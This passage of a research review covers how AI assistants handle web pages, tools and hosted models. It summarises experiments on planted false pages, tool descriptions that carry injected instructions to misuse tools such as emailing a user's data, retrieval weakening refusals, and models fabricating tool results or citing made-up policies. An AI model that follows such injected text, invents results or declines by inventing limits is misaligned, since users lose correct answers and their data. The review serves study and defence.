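Suppose only one page lists a support number for an old printer, and the number is wrong. Rules about obeying instructions in outside content don't apply, because the page gives none. OpenAI's 2025 edition tells the model to express uncertainty where appropriate, and Anthropic's rule on confidence supports this. The assistant should therefore say that it found the number on only one page and could not confirm it.

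It is harder to decide how strongly to word the warning. If 8% of such pages are wrong, as in the earlier illustration, an assistant that warns about every page will do so needlessly 92 times in 100, and users may learn to ignore it. If it warns only about suspicious pages, it will miss a wrong number on one that looks official. Under Google's rule, the answer could be a violation if the number belonged to a fraudster, even though the model could not tell that from the page.

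Two reputable pages may disagree. Under OpenAI's 2025 edition, the model should describe the significant views on contested subjects fairly and take account of the support and evidence for each. This works well if two health agencies recommend different ages for a screening test, since they may have weighed the same evidence differently or be advising different populations. The rule is less helpful when two pages list different telephone numbers, because the user mainly needs to know which one is current. If the pages' dates and owners don't settle that, the assistant can give both numbers and explain the conflict, but only if the search returned both pages. If the ranking left one out, the model would have no sign of the disagreement, and its confidence would be too high even if it followed every rule.

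The last case is a tool that reports success when it has failed. The user asks for a repair appointment, the booking service returns a confirmation, and no appointment exists. The confirmation isn't an instruction, so rules about authority don't help. Anthropic advises Claude to trust an established tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. If that advice were extended to a booking service, Claude would believe the confirmation. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also be honest about what it did and did not do. This forbids hiding a failure it knows about, but if the confirmation misled Claude, it could still report the booking in good faith.

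Cornelißen reports a more relevant rule in OpenAI's newest edition, which forbids the model from claiming to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it has done so. The same principle would require the assistant to distinguish "the service returned a confirmation" from "you have an appointment". The assistant could also look the appointment up afterwards, which would reveal if the service had failed to store it. But the lookup usually goes to the same company's server, so it could repeat the original mistake. Checking every call would slow the assistant down, and none of these rules specifies which actions justify the delay. Checking seems more worthwhile for appointments, payments and deletions than for a weather forecast.

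### Faithfulness or truth

An answer is faithful if its sources support everything in it, and true if it matches the world. An answer that repeats an error from its source is faithful but false. If an assistant silently corrects a page's misprint from memory, its answer can be true without being faithful.

The best argument for faithfulness is that people can check an answer against the page it cites. A developer can automate this check across thousands of answers without establishing whether each one is true. Faithfulness also suits requests about the document itself. Someone who asks what a lease requires wants to know what it says, including any unfair or mistaken clauses.

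It also limits the damage from a model's own memory. Suppose that pages give the right number 92% of the time and the model's memory 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that they never agree on the same wrong number. They then disagree on 26.4% of questions:

- The page is right and the memory wrong on 0.92 × 0.20 = 18.4%.
- The memory is right and the page wrong on 0.08 × 0.80 = 6.4%.
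- Both are wrong on 0.08 × 0.20 = 1.6%.

The page is therefore right in about 70% of the disagreements. A model that always answered from memory instead of the page would lower its accuracy from 92% to 80%, even though each correction of the page might seem justified.

The case for putting truth ahead of faithfulness to the page starts with users' need for correct answers. A disconnected phone number is useless to them even if the assistant copied it accurately. A policy of pure faithfulness also lets anyone who can publish a page and get it ranked choose the assistant's answers. And the figures above reverse for subjects on which the model's memory is more reliable than the page, such as whether to put glue on pizza, where the assistant should nearly always rely on its memory.

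For most questions, an assistant should aim for the truth, though faithfulness is the better test of how it used its sources. An answer can be both true and faithful if it distinguishes "this page lists the number" from "this is the number". Claude's constitution allows for this because its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, meaning claims that Claude itself puts forward as true, so Claude can report a page's contents without vouching for them. However, the distinction takes extra words and is easily lost in a one-line answer or one read aloud.

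### From the document to the deployed assistant

A published rule is good evidence of what a company intends. It lets outsiders identify some failures as breaches of the company's own standard, which would otherwise be a matter of opinion. It is much weaker evidence of what the product does. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. When Microsoft published its draft, it had not yet used the draft in training, according to THE Journal.

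*SpecEval* (2025) tested whether models follow their developers' published rules. It turned the rules into test prompts and used models to judge whether the answers complied. Across 16 models from six developers, it found compliance gaps of up to 20%. A judge that misreads a rule in the same way as the model it is judging would miss the violation, so the method works best as a check on consistency. Testing the rules on outside content also requires realistic pages and tools, including some that give wrong information.

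The public documents may not contain every rule. OpenAI says the public Spec may omit some details but is fully consistent with the behaviour OpenAI intends. Anthropic says it may give Claude supplementary guidelines on matters such as tool integrations, and that these guidelines must not conflict with the constitution.

Most of these rules also apply to a model rather than to a whole assistant. OpenAI's newest edition refers to "GPT" where earlier ones used "the assistant". Microsoft's draft covers its own models, but its Copilot assistant has also used OpenAI's. A firm that rents a model for its printer assistant gets one that follows the rules as well as the supplier trained it to. The supplier's document places no duties on the companies that run the search engine or the booking service.

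Decisions about search can matter as much as the model's behaviour. Microsoft says that Copilot, where appropriate, bases its answers on "existing, high-ranking content from the web", so the ranking helps determine which content Copilot uses. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering developers healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Someone has to decide which studies to include in that index and when to remove retracted ones. A model that follows every rule in the Spec could still give outdated medical advice if the index is badly maintained.

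## Controlled experiments with search rankings and retrieved pages

A published rule can tell a model to be sceptical of weak websites, but it takes an experiment to show how much such a website changes the answer. Most laboratory experiments share one design. Researchers keep the question and the model fixed, change one property of the retrieved material, such as its order, date or wording, and compare the answers. If Y is 1 when an answer cites a certain page and 0 when it does not, then:

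effect of the change = average Y with the change − average Y without it

Watching an assistant at work cannot give this figure, because pages that rank higher also tend to be better.

Researchers also have to allow for chance, since a language model can respond differently to identical input. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, had a model answer twice from the same material, and its decision whether to cite a page changed in 15% of cases. An experiment that compares one answer before a change with one answer after it will therefore pick up some differences that the change did not cause.

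### Two effects of rank

Ranking determines which pages reach the model and the order in which they appear in its input. Most experiments measure only the effect of order, by rearranging pages that the model already has.

Selvam and Ghosh had an assistant running on GPT-5.4 answer 129 everyday questions using real web searches that each returned five pages. The assistant cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a list and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. To find out how much of this gap came from order alone, they took 113 pairs of pages that came from the same search and supported the same fact. They swapped the two pages in each pair, kept the rest of the record identical and had the model write its answer again.

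Placing a page above the other in its pair made the model 7.9 percentage points more likely to cite it. In a second set of pairs, held out for confirmation, the effect was zero. These results are not exactly comparable with the 42-point gap between first and fifth place, because a swap may move a page by only one place. But the comparison suggests that the model cites top-ranked pages mainly because those pages answer the question well.

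*What Gets Cited* (2026) reports a far larger effect. Its experiment gave models two sources at a time and recorded which one the answer cited first. The odds ratios for listing a source first rather than second ranged from 1,795 to more than 10,000 across the six models. For comparison, if a model cited a source first in 98% of trials when it was listed first and in 2% when it was listed second, the odds would be 49 to 1 and 1 to 49, giving an odds ratio of 49 × 49, or about 2,400.

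The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A model that works through its sources in order will cite the first one first, even if it relies on both equally. The large ratios are therefore good evidence of citation order but little evidence of which source influenced the answer.

### Publication dates

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested how dates affect a model's rankings, using two standard collections of 53 and 76 search queries. For each query, a model ranked 100 passages by relevance. The researchers then added a date to the start of each passage, changing nothing else, and had the model rank the passages again. The dates ran from 1926 for the passage the model had originally ranked first to 2025 for the one it had ranked last.

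In a second test, four of the seven models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked the model to choose again. The table gives the ranking results for the larger collection and the share of choices that reversed in the second test, which used the smaller collection.

| Model | Average move per passage | Top ten became newer by | Choices reversed |
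|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 places | 3.0 years | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 2.3 places | 1.9 years | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 places | 1.4 years | Not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.3 places | 4.8 years | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4 places | 2.2 years | 21.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.7 places | 2.8 years | 12.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.3 places | 1.5 years | 8.9% |

The dates were one year apart, so a top ten that is 4.8 years newer consists of passages that had ranked, on average, 4.8 places lower. Sorting purely by date would have made the top ten 90 years newer, so the average effect is modest by comparison, although one passage moved 95 places.

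Even these figures may overstate the influence of dates. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates and the bottom ten with the newest, so any reshuffling, even one unrelated to dates, would make the top ten newer and the bottom ten older. Fang and colleagues found a newer top, an older bottom and little change in the middle, and they attribute this to a preference for recent content, but random disturbance would produce the same pattern. The second test has a similar problem, because any change in the model's choice would be a change away from the passage it first chose. Putting the same date on every passage would show how much movement comes just from adding a line of text.

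A preference for newer pages is also sometimes correct. A recent page is usually the better source for a printer company's telephone number, for example. But the preference is risky because dates are easy to change. Fang and colleagues note that most updates to web pages are minor edits that reset the date without changing the substance.

### Writing pages for AI answers

Generative engine optimisation means writing or editing pages so that AI answers cite them. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in 2024 and showed that editing a page's content could make it more visible in these answers. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), by Wan and colleagues, paired disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages that disagreed. A page's relevance to the question affected its influence much more than its style did. Adding references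 or sounding confident tended to have no effect on that influence or to reduce it.

Later experiments tested how much editing a page helps when it competes with other good pages. Selvam and Ghosh had a model write pairs of pages that gave the same facts, one in continuous prose and the other under headings with lists and tables. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). Its chance of receiving any citation was 4.5 percentage points higher, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4, so the true effect could be zero. Structured formatting seems to increase how often the model cites a page it would have cited anyway. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, so layout may not explain the whole gain.

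Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, studied an earlier step, the choice of sources. The experiments used shopping searches, each with seven to ten results consisting of an address, a title and a short extract. A model had to pick the three most relevant. Smirnov ran 90 searches seven times each, once unchanged and once with each of six variations:

- more random word choice
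- shuffled results
- shuffled addresses
- a slightly different prompt
- a very different prompt
- another model

If the model picked three of seven results at random, it would pick a given result all seven times with probability (3/7)⁷, or about 0.27%. Fewer than two of the 90 searches should contain a result picked all seven times, but Smirnov found 48. In 30 searches, there were at least two results that the model never picked. This is weaker evidence, because with ten results on the list it would happen by chance in almost one search in five.

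These figures rule out random choice, but consistently picking the same results is a bias only if the results are equally good. Smirnov argues that they mostly were, citing a search for $10 Starbucks gift cards. The model picked listings from Best Buy and Amazon all seven times and Starbucks' own page only twice. But the extract from the Starbucks page was mostly repeated text about carousel slides, so a sensible shopper might also have skipped it.

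Smirnov then trained a small model to rewrite one result's extract, rewarding it whenever GPT-4.1 nano picked that result. Training failed when the rewriter was given only its own extract, but worked when it was also given the competitors' extracts. Smirnov concludes that a result needs to look better than the others on the list, and that no single style always wins. The rewriter also learned to lengthen extracts, which helped the result get picked, until Smirnov added a length penalty to the reward.

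The model picked one Walmart listing only after its extract was rewritten. But the new extract offered delivery and in-store pick-up, which appeared in Best Buy's extract and not in Walmart's original. In another test, Smirnov put a harmful claim into a competitor's extract, and the rewriter copied it into its own text, which the model then picked. Automated optimisation can thus spread false statements that the page's owner never intended to make. This was a single example, and two other attempts to get the model to pick harmful text failed.

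The training worked against GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano, but not against GPT-5 mini. Shuffling tests suggest this is because GPT-5 mini's choices depended most on the addresses, which the rewriter could not change, while the two GPT-4.1 models depended most on the extracts. A well-known address is harder to imitate than a good sentence, though relying on addresses also favours established sites. In most runs, the model returned only the numbers of three results without opening a page or writing an answer, so the experiments measure which results the model selects, not what a user would read.

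### Adding one unreliable page

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested whether a false page makes the answer wrong. They created four small invented internets with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. Because the people, companies and events were fictional, models could not answer from training. Six OpenAI models each tried 587 questions ten times under two conditions. Search worked normally in one condition, while in the other the first search also returned a false but plausible article, written for that topic, as the top result.

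The false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The models could search again and read as many articles as they liked, and the true claims appeared in several articles while the false claim usually appeared in only one. But the models rarely searched further, and they stayed confident when wrong.

This experiment changed two things at once by adding the false article and ranking it first. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) placed their unreliable page last, after five real Google results, and still saw high failure rates. They wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: false information, advertising, bias, harmful output and prompt injection. They ran these on 17 models in three set-ups.

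GPT-4.1 mini gave an unsafe answer in 90.5% of trials when it received the search results for the user's question. The rate was 77.8% when it could call the search tool itself, and 57.4% in a "deep research" set-up that splits up the question and reviews what it has found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the search tool gave an unsafe answer in only 4.6% of trials, so the choice of model mattered more than the set-up.

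Allowing more searches helped only when the model ran them. With a limit of nine searches, GPT-4.1 mini failed in 74.3% of trials when it chose how many to run, and in 36.7% when the software required all nine. Failure rates also fell when each search returned more genuine results alongside the bad one.

The results also depended on the kind of content. GPT-5 with the search tool never followed an injected instruction but was still vulnerable to other risks, and false information was the most dangerous category overall. This fits the earlier distinction between following instructions in outside content and accepting its claims as true.

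These percentages are not failure rates for real assistants. Dong and colleagues kept only the cases in which a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, had already given an unsafe answer, so the set leaves out pages that would fool nobody. Both experiments also assume that the search has already returned the bad page. In ordinary use:

P(misled) = P(page retrieved) × P(misled, given that it was retrieved)

If a planted page reached the model in 1% of searches, a failure rate of 77.8% would become about 0.8%. Only tests on the live web can measure how often planted pages reach the model. Dong and colleagues report that 380 of 8,933 highly ranked results (4.3%) came from content farms and similar sites, but they identified these by shallow text, heavy advertising or missing sources, not by whether their claims were false. The invented internets each contain fewer than 4,000 articles, so they may offer a model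 fewer good pages to check against than the real web does.

### When a page contradicts the model's training

Both experiments left the model with little relevant knowledge of its own, since Shah and Ozgur invented their facts and Dong and colleagues set their cases after the models' training data ended. Often, though, a model has learned something that a page contradicts. Probability theory gives a standard for what it should then believe:

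odds after reading = odds before reading × R

R is how many times more likely a page is to make a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the model's training gives the claim a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, and R is 10. After the model reads the page, the odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%, so it should still doubt the claim. A second, independent page of the same quality that makes the same claim raises the odds to 100 to 19, or about 84%. If the second page copied the first, the figure stays at 34%.

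To follow this standard, a model has to judge how reliable each page is and whether the pages are independent. Models seem to have trouble judging reliability. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), an experiment on how models update their confidence, reports that models used unreliable evidence in their answers, but their confidence did not properly reflect its unreliability. Wan and colleagues' finding about relevance also suggests this problem, because anyone can write a page that closely matches a question, whether or not the page is true.

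In the invented internets, models often followed one false article even when several true ones were available, partly because they seldom searched for the others. Even when they searched widely, they often failed to combine what they found. Dong and colleagues found that extra genuine pages reduced failures, which suggests that agreement between pages has more influence when the model has those pages in its context.

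Dong and colleagues also compared an assistant's yes-or-no answers to 1,000 health questions with and without search. The answer changed for 46 questions (4.6%), often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment after the assistant had read anecdotes or poor-quality sites. The 1,000 questions include those where the search results agreed with the model. Random variation may account for some of the changes.

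*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that models frequently added material from their training even when told to answer only from retrieved documents. This matters most when that training included information the developer wanted the model to withhold.

### Retrieval and refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but mostly on requests without attached documents. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and had another model, Llama Guard 2, judge the answers. Eight of the eleven gave unsafe answers much more often with the paragraphs. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed very low in both conditions.

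Only 5.3% of the retrieved document sets contained a harmful answer to the question. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of questions when given those sets and 7.9% when given harmless ones. But harmless sets were so much more common that they accounted for 81.8% of its unsafe answers. In some of these answers, the model applied harmless information to a harmful use, while in others it drew on its own knowledge.

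In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (first released as *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*), Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared five models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with web search. On one set of harmful requests, Gemma 3 4B refused 88% without retrieval, 63% with Wikipedia and 61% with web search. For a small Llama model, retrieving a single document caused most of the decline, and retrieving more or better documents changed little. On harmless requests, web search had no measurable effect on the Llama model's safety score.

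Experiments in 2026 that varied the retrieved text contradict Yu and colleagues' conclusion that such text weakens safety whatever it contains. The design Yu and colleagues used can't establish that conclusion, because switching on retrieval also gave the model new instructions to search and summarise.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows how often each model answered the questions correctly, so lower rates are safer.

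| Model | No documents | Documents include the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Unrelated documents made every model safer, partly because the models often said that the documents lacked the information, which is different from declining to help. Documents containing the answer caused by far the largest increases. A correct answer may still be harmless, so three automated judges also rated harmfulness. In their ratings, documents on the same topic left harmfulness about the same or lower for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, but raised it slightly for Phi and clearly for Qwen. The 2025 finding about harmless documents therefore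 held for only some models.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) sorted 1,405 real web pages, matched to 320 harmful requests, by whether they discouraged or assisted the behaviour. GPT-4o scored the answers of eight open models from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.72 with unrelated pages, 1.80 with no page, 2.25 with pages that warned against the behaviour and 2.91 with the pages that assisted it most. In one case, a page about fire wardens and evacuation led a Qwen model to write a bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page.

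Nawal and colleagues suggest that a page on the topic activates related knowledge the model learned in training. The harmful details were often missing from the page, and masking its topic words restored refusals. The score also depended somewhat on timing, averaging 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request and 2.44 when it had fetched the same page in an earlier turn.

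The two 2026 experiments largely agree on how harmless pages on the same topic affect the models they share, although their overall results seem to differ. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, warning pages raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90. Gemma 3 12B's score did not rise, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose too little to be reliable. Qwen was also the exception in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment. How a model was trained seems to determine whether harmless pages weaken its refusals.

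The percentages depend heavily on which automated judge is used. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's three judges agreed only moderately, and on questions about fraud, one flagged 0.2% of answers as unsafe and another flagged 16.2%. The differences between conditions were more consistent across judges, so An and colleagues' comparison of the same model with and without documents is more trustworthy than their 9.2% figure, which comes from a single judge.

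The effect was much smaller for most commercial models. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 and those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. Newer models have since replaced these and nearly all the others in these experiments. Outsiders may struggle to test the replacements. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them the harmful questions would have broken the suppliers' terms of service, and they asked researchers with internal access to run the test and publish the results.

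## Controlled experiments with third-party tools and hosted models

A tool can affect an assistant in three ways, whereas a retrieved page can do so only through its text. The tool's description influences whether the model chooses it, its output influences the answer, and its side effects, such as booking a repair, change the world outside the conversation. A hosted model can also change without notice. Researchers have studied tools mostly by altering them and recording how a model responds. They study hosted models by comparing a service's answers with those it should give.

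### How a description affects the choice of tool

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of a tool's description could decide which of two equally good tools a model uses. They took 258 questions from a standard benchmark, each with one tool that could answer it. For each question, they added a second tool that was identical except for a digit in its name and an edited description.

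The order of the tools affected which one a model called, even when their descriptions were the same. GPT-4.1 correctly called the first tool on the list in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly called the second. The researchers therefore asked each question twice, once with each tool first. The table shows how often the models correctly called the edited tool and the original. The two figures need not add up to 100%, because a model could call both tools or make a mistake.

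| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the tool and urges its use | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Says it is actively maintained | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Names Google as the developer | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
| Adds an example of use | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |
| Combines several edits | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

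Ten models chose the tool with praise and urging added to its description an average of 81.8% of the time, against 7.3% for the original. Both tools did the same job, so the models still answered about as many questions correctly. Users would lose out only if the better-advertised tool were worse or more expensive. The models also had no other reason to prefer one tool, so the same wording would probably help less if a rival clearly suited the question better.

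Some of these edits are good practice. The Model Context Protocol recommends including examples of use, which can help a model call a tool correctly. But a company can add an example or a boast without improving the tool, so Faghih and colleagues suggest also giving models a record of each tool's past behavior.

### Descriptions that contain instructions

A tool description can also contain an instruction unrelated to the tool's purpose. Because the model reads all the descriptions before choosing a tool, such an instruction can work even if the model never calls that tool. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,348 test cases built around 45 real servers and 353 of their tools. Each case adds one tool with a misleading description and gives the model an ordinary request. The attack succeeded if the model then called a legitimate tool in a harmful way, such as by sending the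 user's email to a stranger.

The attacks' average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. It ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for o1-mini. Instructions that altered a detail of an action the user had requested worked best, at 46.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the instruction.

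The researchers conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate at all four sizes of Qwen3, from 14.0% to 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Size had a less consistent effect. With reasoning on, the 14-billion version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one.

Newer models may resist injected instructions better. GPT-5 followed none in Dong and colleagues' search experiment, but those instructions were in web pages rather than tool descriptions, and results can differ greatly between the two. *MCPTox* found that harmful instructions written for tool results almost never worked when moved into tool descriptions. The benchmark connects every model to a bad tool from the start, so its percentages don't show how often users encounter one.

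### Wrong results that look right

A tool that crashes usually returns an error message, but one that returns the wrong warranty date appears to have worked. Kraishan (2026) compared these two situations in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families carried out 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In most trials, the software replaced the result of one tool call with either an error or an altered result in the same format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

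The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They did the same in 26.8% of trials where the call succeeded, so the wrong values raised that rate by only about 32 percentage points. Another model judged these reactions from what the tested models wrote, so a model that noticed an error but didn't mention it counted as missing it.

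Reasoning models detected problems less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 points on average. For two Claude models, Kraishan also added an instruction to check every result. These models detected 59.6% of wrong values with the instruction and 60.6% without it.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested newer models on data analysis. One task was to find the store with the highest revenue. The tool returned the right amount with the wrong store's name, while the original table remained correct and available. Checking whether the amount was plausible would not reveal this error. On 118 tasks of this general kind, a GPT model succeeded 92% to 99% of the time with unaltered tool results, depending on the software that ran it, and 59% to 67% of the time with altered results.

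Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of the tasks with one attempt and on all of them with two. It reached only 90% when the second attempt began with its first answer and an instruction to verify it. These results may overstate the benefit of a second attempt, because the software altered only the first result and later calls could return correct data.

A smaller experiment used 24 tasks and ran the second stage twice for each. When that stage received correct data, fresh attempts succeeded in all 48 runs and reviews of the first answer succeeded in 47. When the data were still wrong, both methods failed every time. Checking a repair appointment with the service that booked it has the same weakness, because the service may return the same wrong data.

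Models can also invent a value when a tool supplies none. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, wrote 1,024 test items in which the tool always returned something unusable. In 14.10% of responses, the model either stated a value that the result could not support or declined by citing a made-up policy or limitation. Requiring the model to state first whether retrieval had succeeded or failed cut the rate to 0.87%. This worked much better than Kraishan's general instruction to check, probably because the model could detect these failures by checking for them. The requirement is unlikely to help when a tool returns a wrong date in the right format.

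The researchers created every fault in these experiments, so the results don't show how often real tools return wrong values. Tao and Yin say that naturally occurring errors remain untested. A developer can count error messages in its logs, but it would have to check a sample of results against another source to estimate the number of silent errors.

### Effects outside the conversation

The final state of the files, bookings and other records shows whether a fault also changed what the agent did. In Kraishan's trials, two fault-free runs ended in matching states 63.3% of the time. A run with one wrong value matched a fault-free run by the same model almost as often, in 60.4% of trials, but removing a tool that the task needed reduced the match to 39.9%. The measure covers only the stored records, so a model could tell the user something false and still score perfectly.

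Retrying a failed tool call can cause side effects. After a fault, models called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, usually with changed inputs. Repeated searches mostly waste time, but repeated booking requests could leave a user with several appointments. The experiment may understate this risk because its simulated faults never left an action half finished, as a real outage might.

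### Hosted models that change

A developer that rents a model sends requests to a supplier and receives text back, but cannot see which model wrote it. The supplier may update the model for safety, move it to different hardware, or save money through quantisation, which stores the model's internal numbers less precisely. In an early study of this problem, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tracked how ChatGPT's capabilities changed over time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes that study as showing drift in ChatGPT's behaviour.

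Some changes to hosted models are accidental. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite this case as a reason for outsiders to monitor hosted models. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model, which it disclosed in its public changelog.

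Eight out of 53 is about 15%, but this is not an estimate for the whole market, because the researchers chose inexpensive services on which their method worked. A change in output also does not mean that the answers got worse.

### Model Equality Testing

To find out whether a service is running the model it advertises, a developer can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference copy gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the service does. The hypothesis under test is that they are the same for every prompt in the chosen set:

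H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from both sources. The test then measures how similar the answers are within each source and between the two sources:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, y and y′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the service, and E means an average. The simplest version of k that worked well compares two answers position by position and scores how many characters match. If, on average, 60% of positions match within each source but only 55% match between them, the MMD is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. If 60% also matched between the sources, it would be zero.

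Chance alone can produce a small positive MMD, so the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 0.10 or more, the test rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the median power was 77.4% for models that had been quantised or watermarked (watermarking slightly changes word choice to make text traceable). Power was much lower for the mildest form of quantisation. When the researchers swapped in a completely different model, the test always detected the swap unless both models were from the Llama family.

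Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published models. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The services from Together AI, Microsoft's Azure and Deepinfra passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

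A failed test does not show that a company deceived anyone, because different software can produce detectably different answers from the same model, as Cai and colleagues point out. The test also needs a reference copy of the model, which outsiders can run for Llama but not for Claude or GPT. A developer that rents a closed model can compare new answers with ones it saved earlier. This tests whether the model has changed since then, but not whether it was originally the advertised model.

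### Detecting a supplier that hides the switch

Cai and colleagues examined how a supplier could avoid detection. When only 20% of the answers came from a quantised model, the detection rate of Model Equality Testing fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate and so no better than guessing. A supplier could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

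Log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token (a word or part of a word), reveal smaller differences. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can detect a single step of further training from one token of output per request. But many suppliers don't provide log probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that detected a range of substitutions, but the test requires a local copy of the genuine model, so it works only for open models.

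The 2026 method that found the eight changes needs neither log probabilities nor a local copy of the model. It searches for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words. Even a tiny change to the model can then make one of those words appear nearly every time. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for Model Equality Testing, which gives slightly less accurate results. Like the other tests based on outputs, the method can miss a switch that affects only other customers' requests.

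Secure hardware could settle the question more directly by certifying which software and model processed a request. In Cai and colleagues' trial with 64 simultaneous requests, the hardware slowed text generation by less than 3%. But the supplier has to install it and let customers check the certificates, so a developer cannot adopt it alone.

The problem appears to be worse among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model services from three popular resellers and found that 11 did not match the advertised model. In trials with known models, the identification method wrongly flagged 3% of genuine ones, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected among 24 services. The resellers' "Gemini 2.5 Flash" answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. The researchers don't extend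 these results to the 14 other resellers they identified.

A reseller can also interfere with tool use. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) reports that four resellers returned tool calls in response to requests that disabled tools. A developer that relies on a reseller should therefore block forbidden tool calls in its own software. The researchers found no confirmed cases of injected content in 3,332 responses to ordinary programming requests.

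### A regression test with 200 prompts

Most developers care more about whether their product still works than about which model they are renting. They can check this with a regression test, which repeats a fixed set of prompts after a possible change. Suppose the printer firm has 200 prompts with known answers, and its assistant answered 190 of them (95%) correctly last month but 180 (90%) today.

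If the firm saved only the totals, it can treat the two runs as independent. The combined pass rate is 370 out of 400, or 92.5%, which gives a standard error of:

√(0.925 × 0.075 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0263

The drop is 0.05 / 0.0263 ≈ 1.90 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 5.8% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. The firm still can't rule out a real decline, because with 200 prompts per run the test would detect a fall from 95% to 90% only about half the time. Raising the detection rate to 80% would take about 435 prompts per run.

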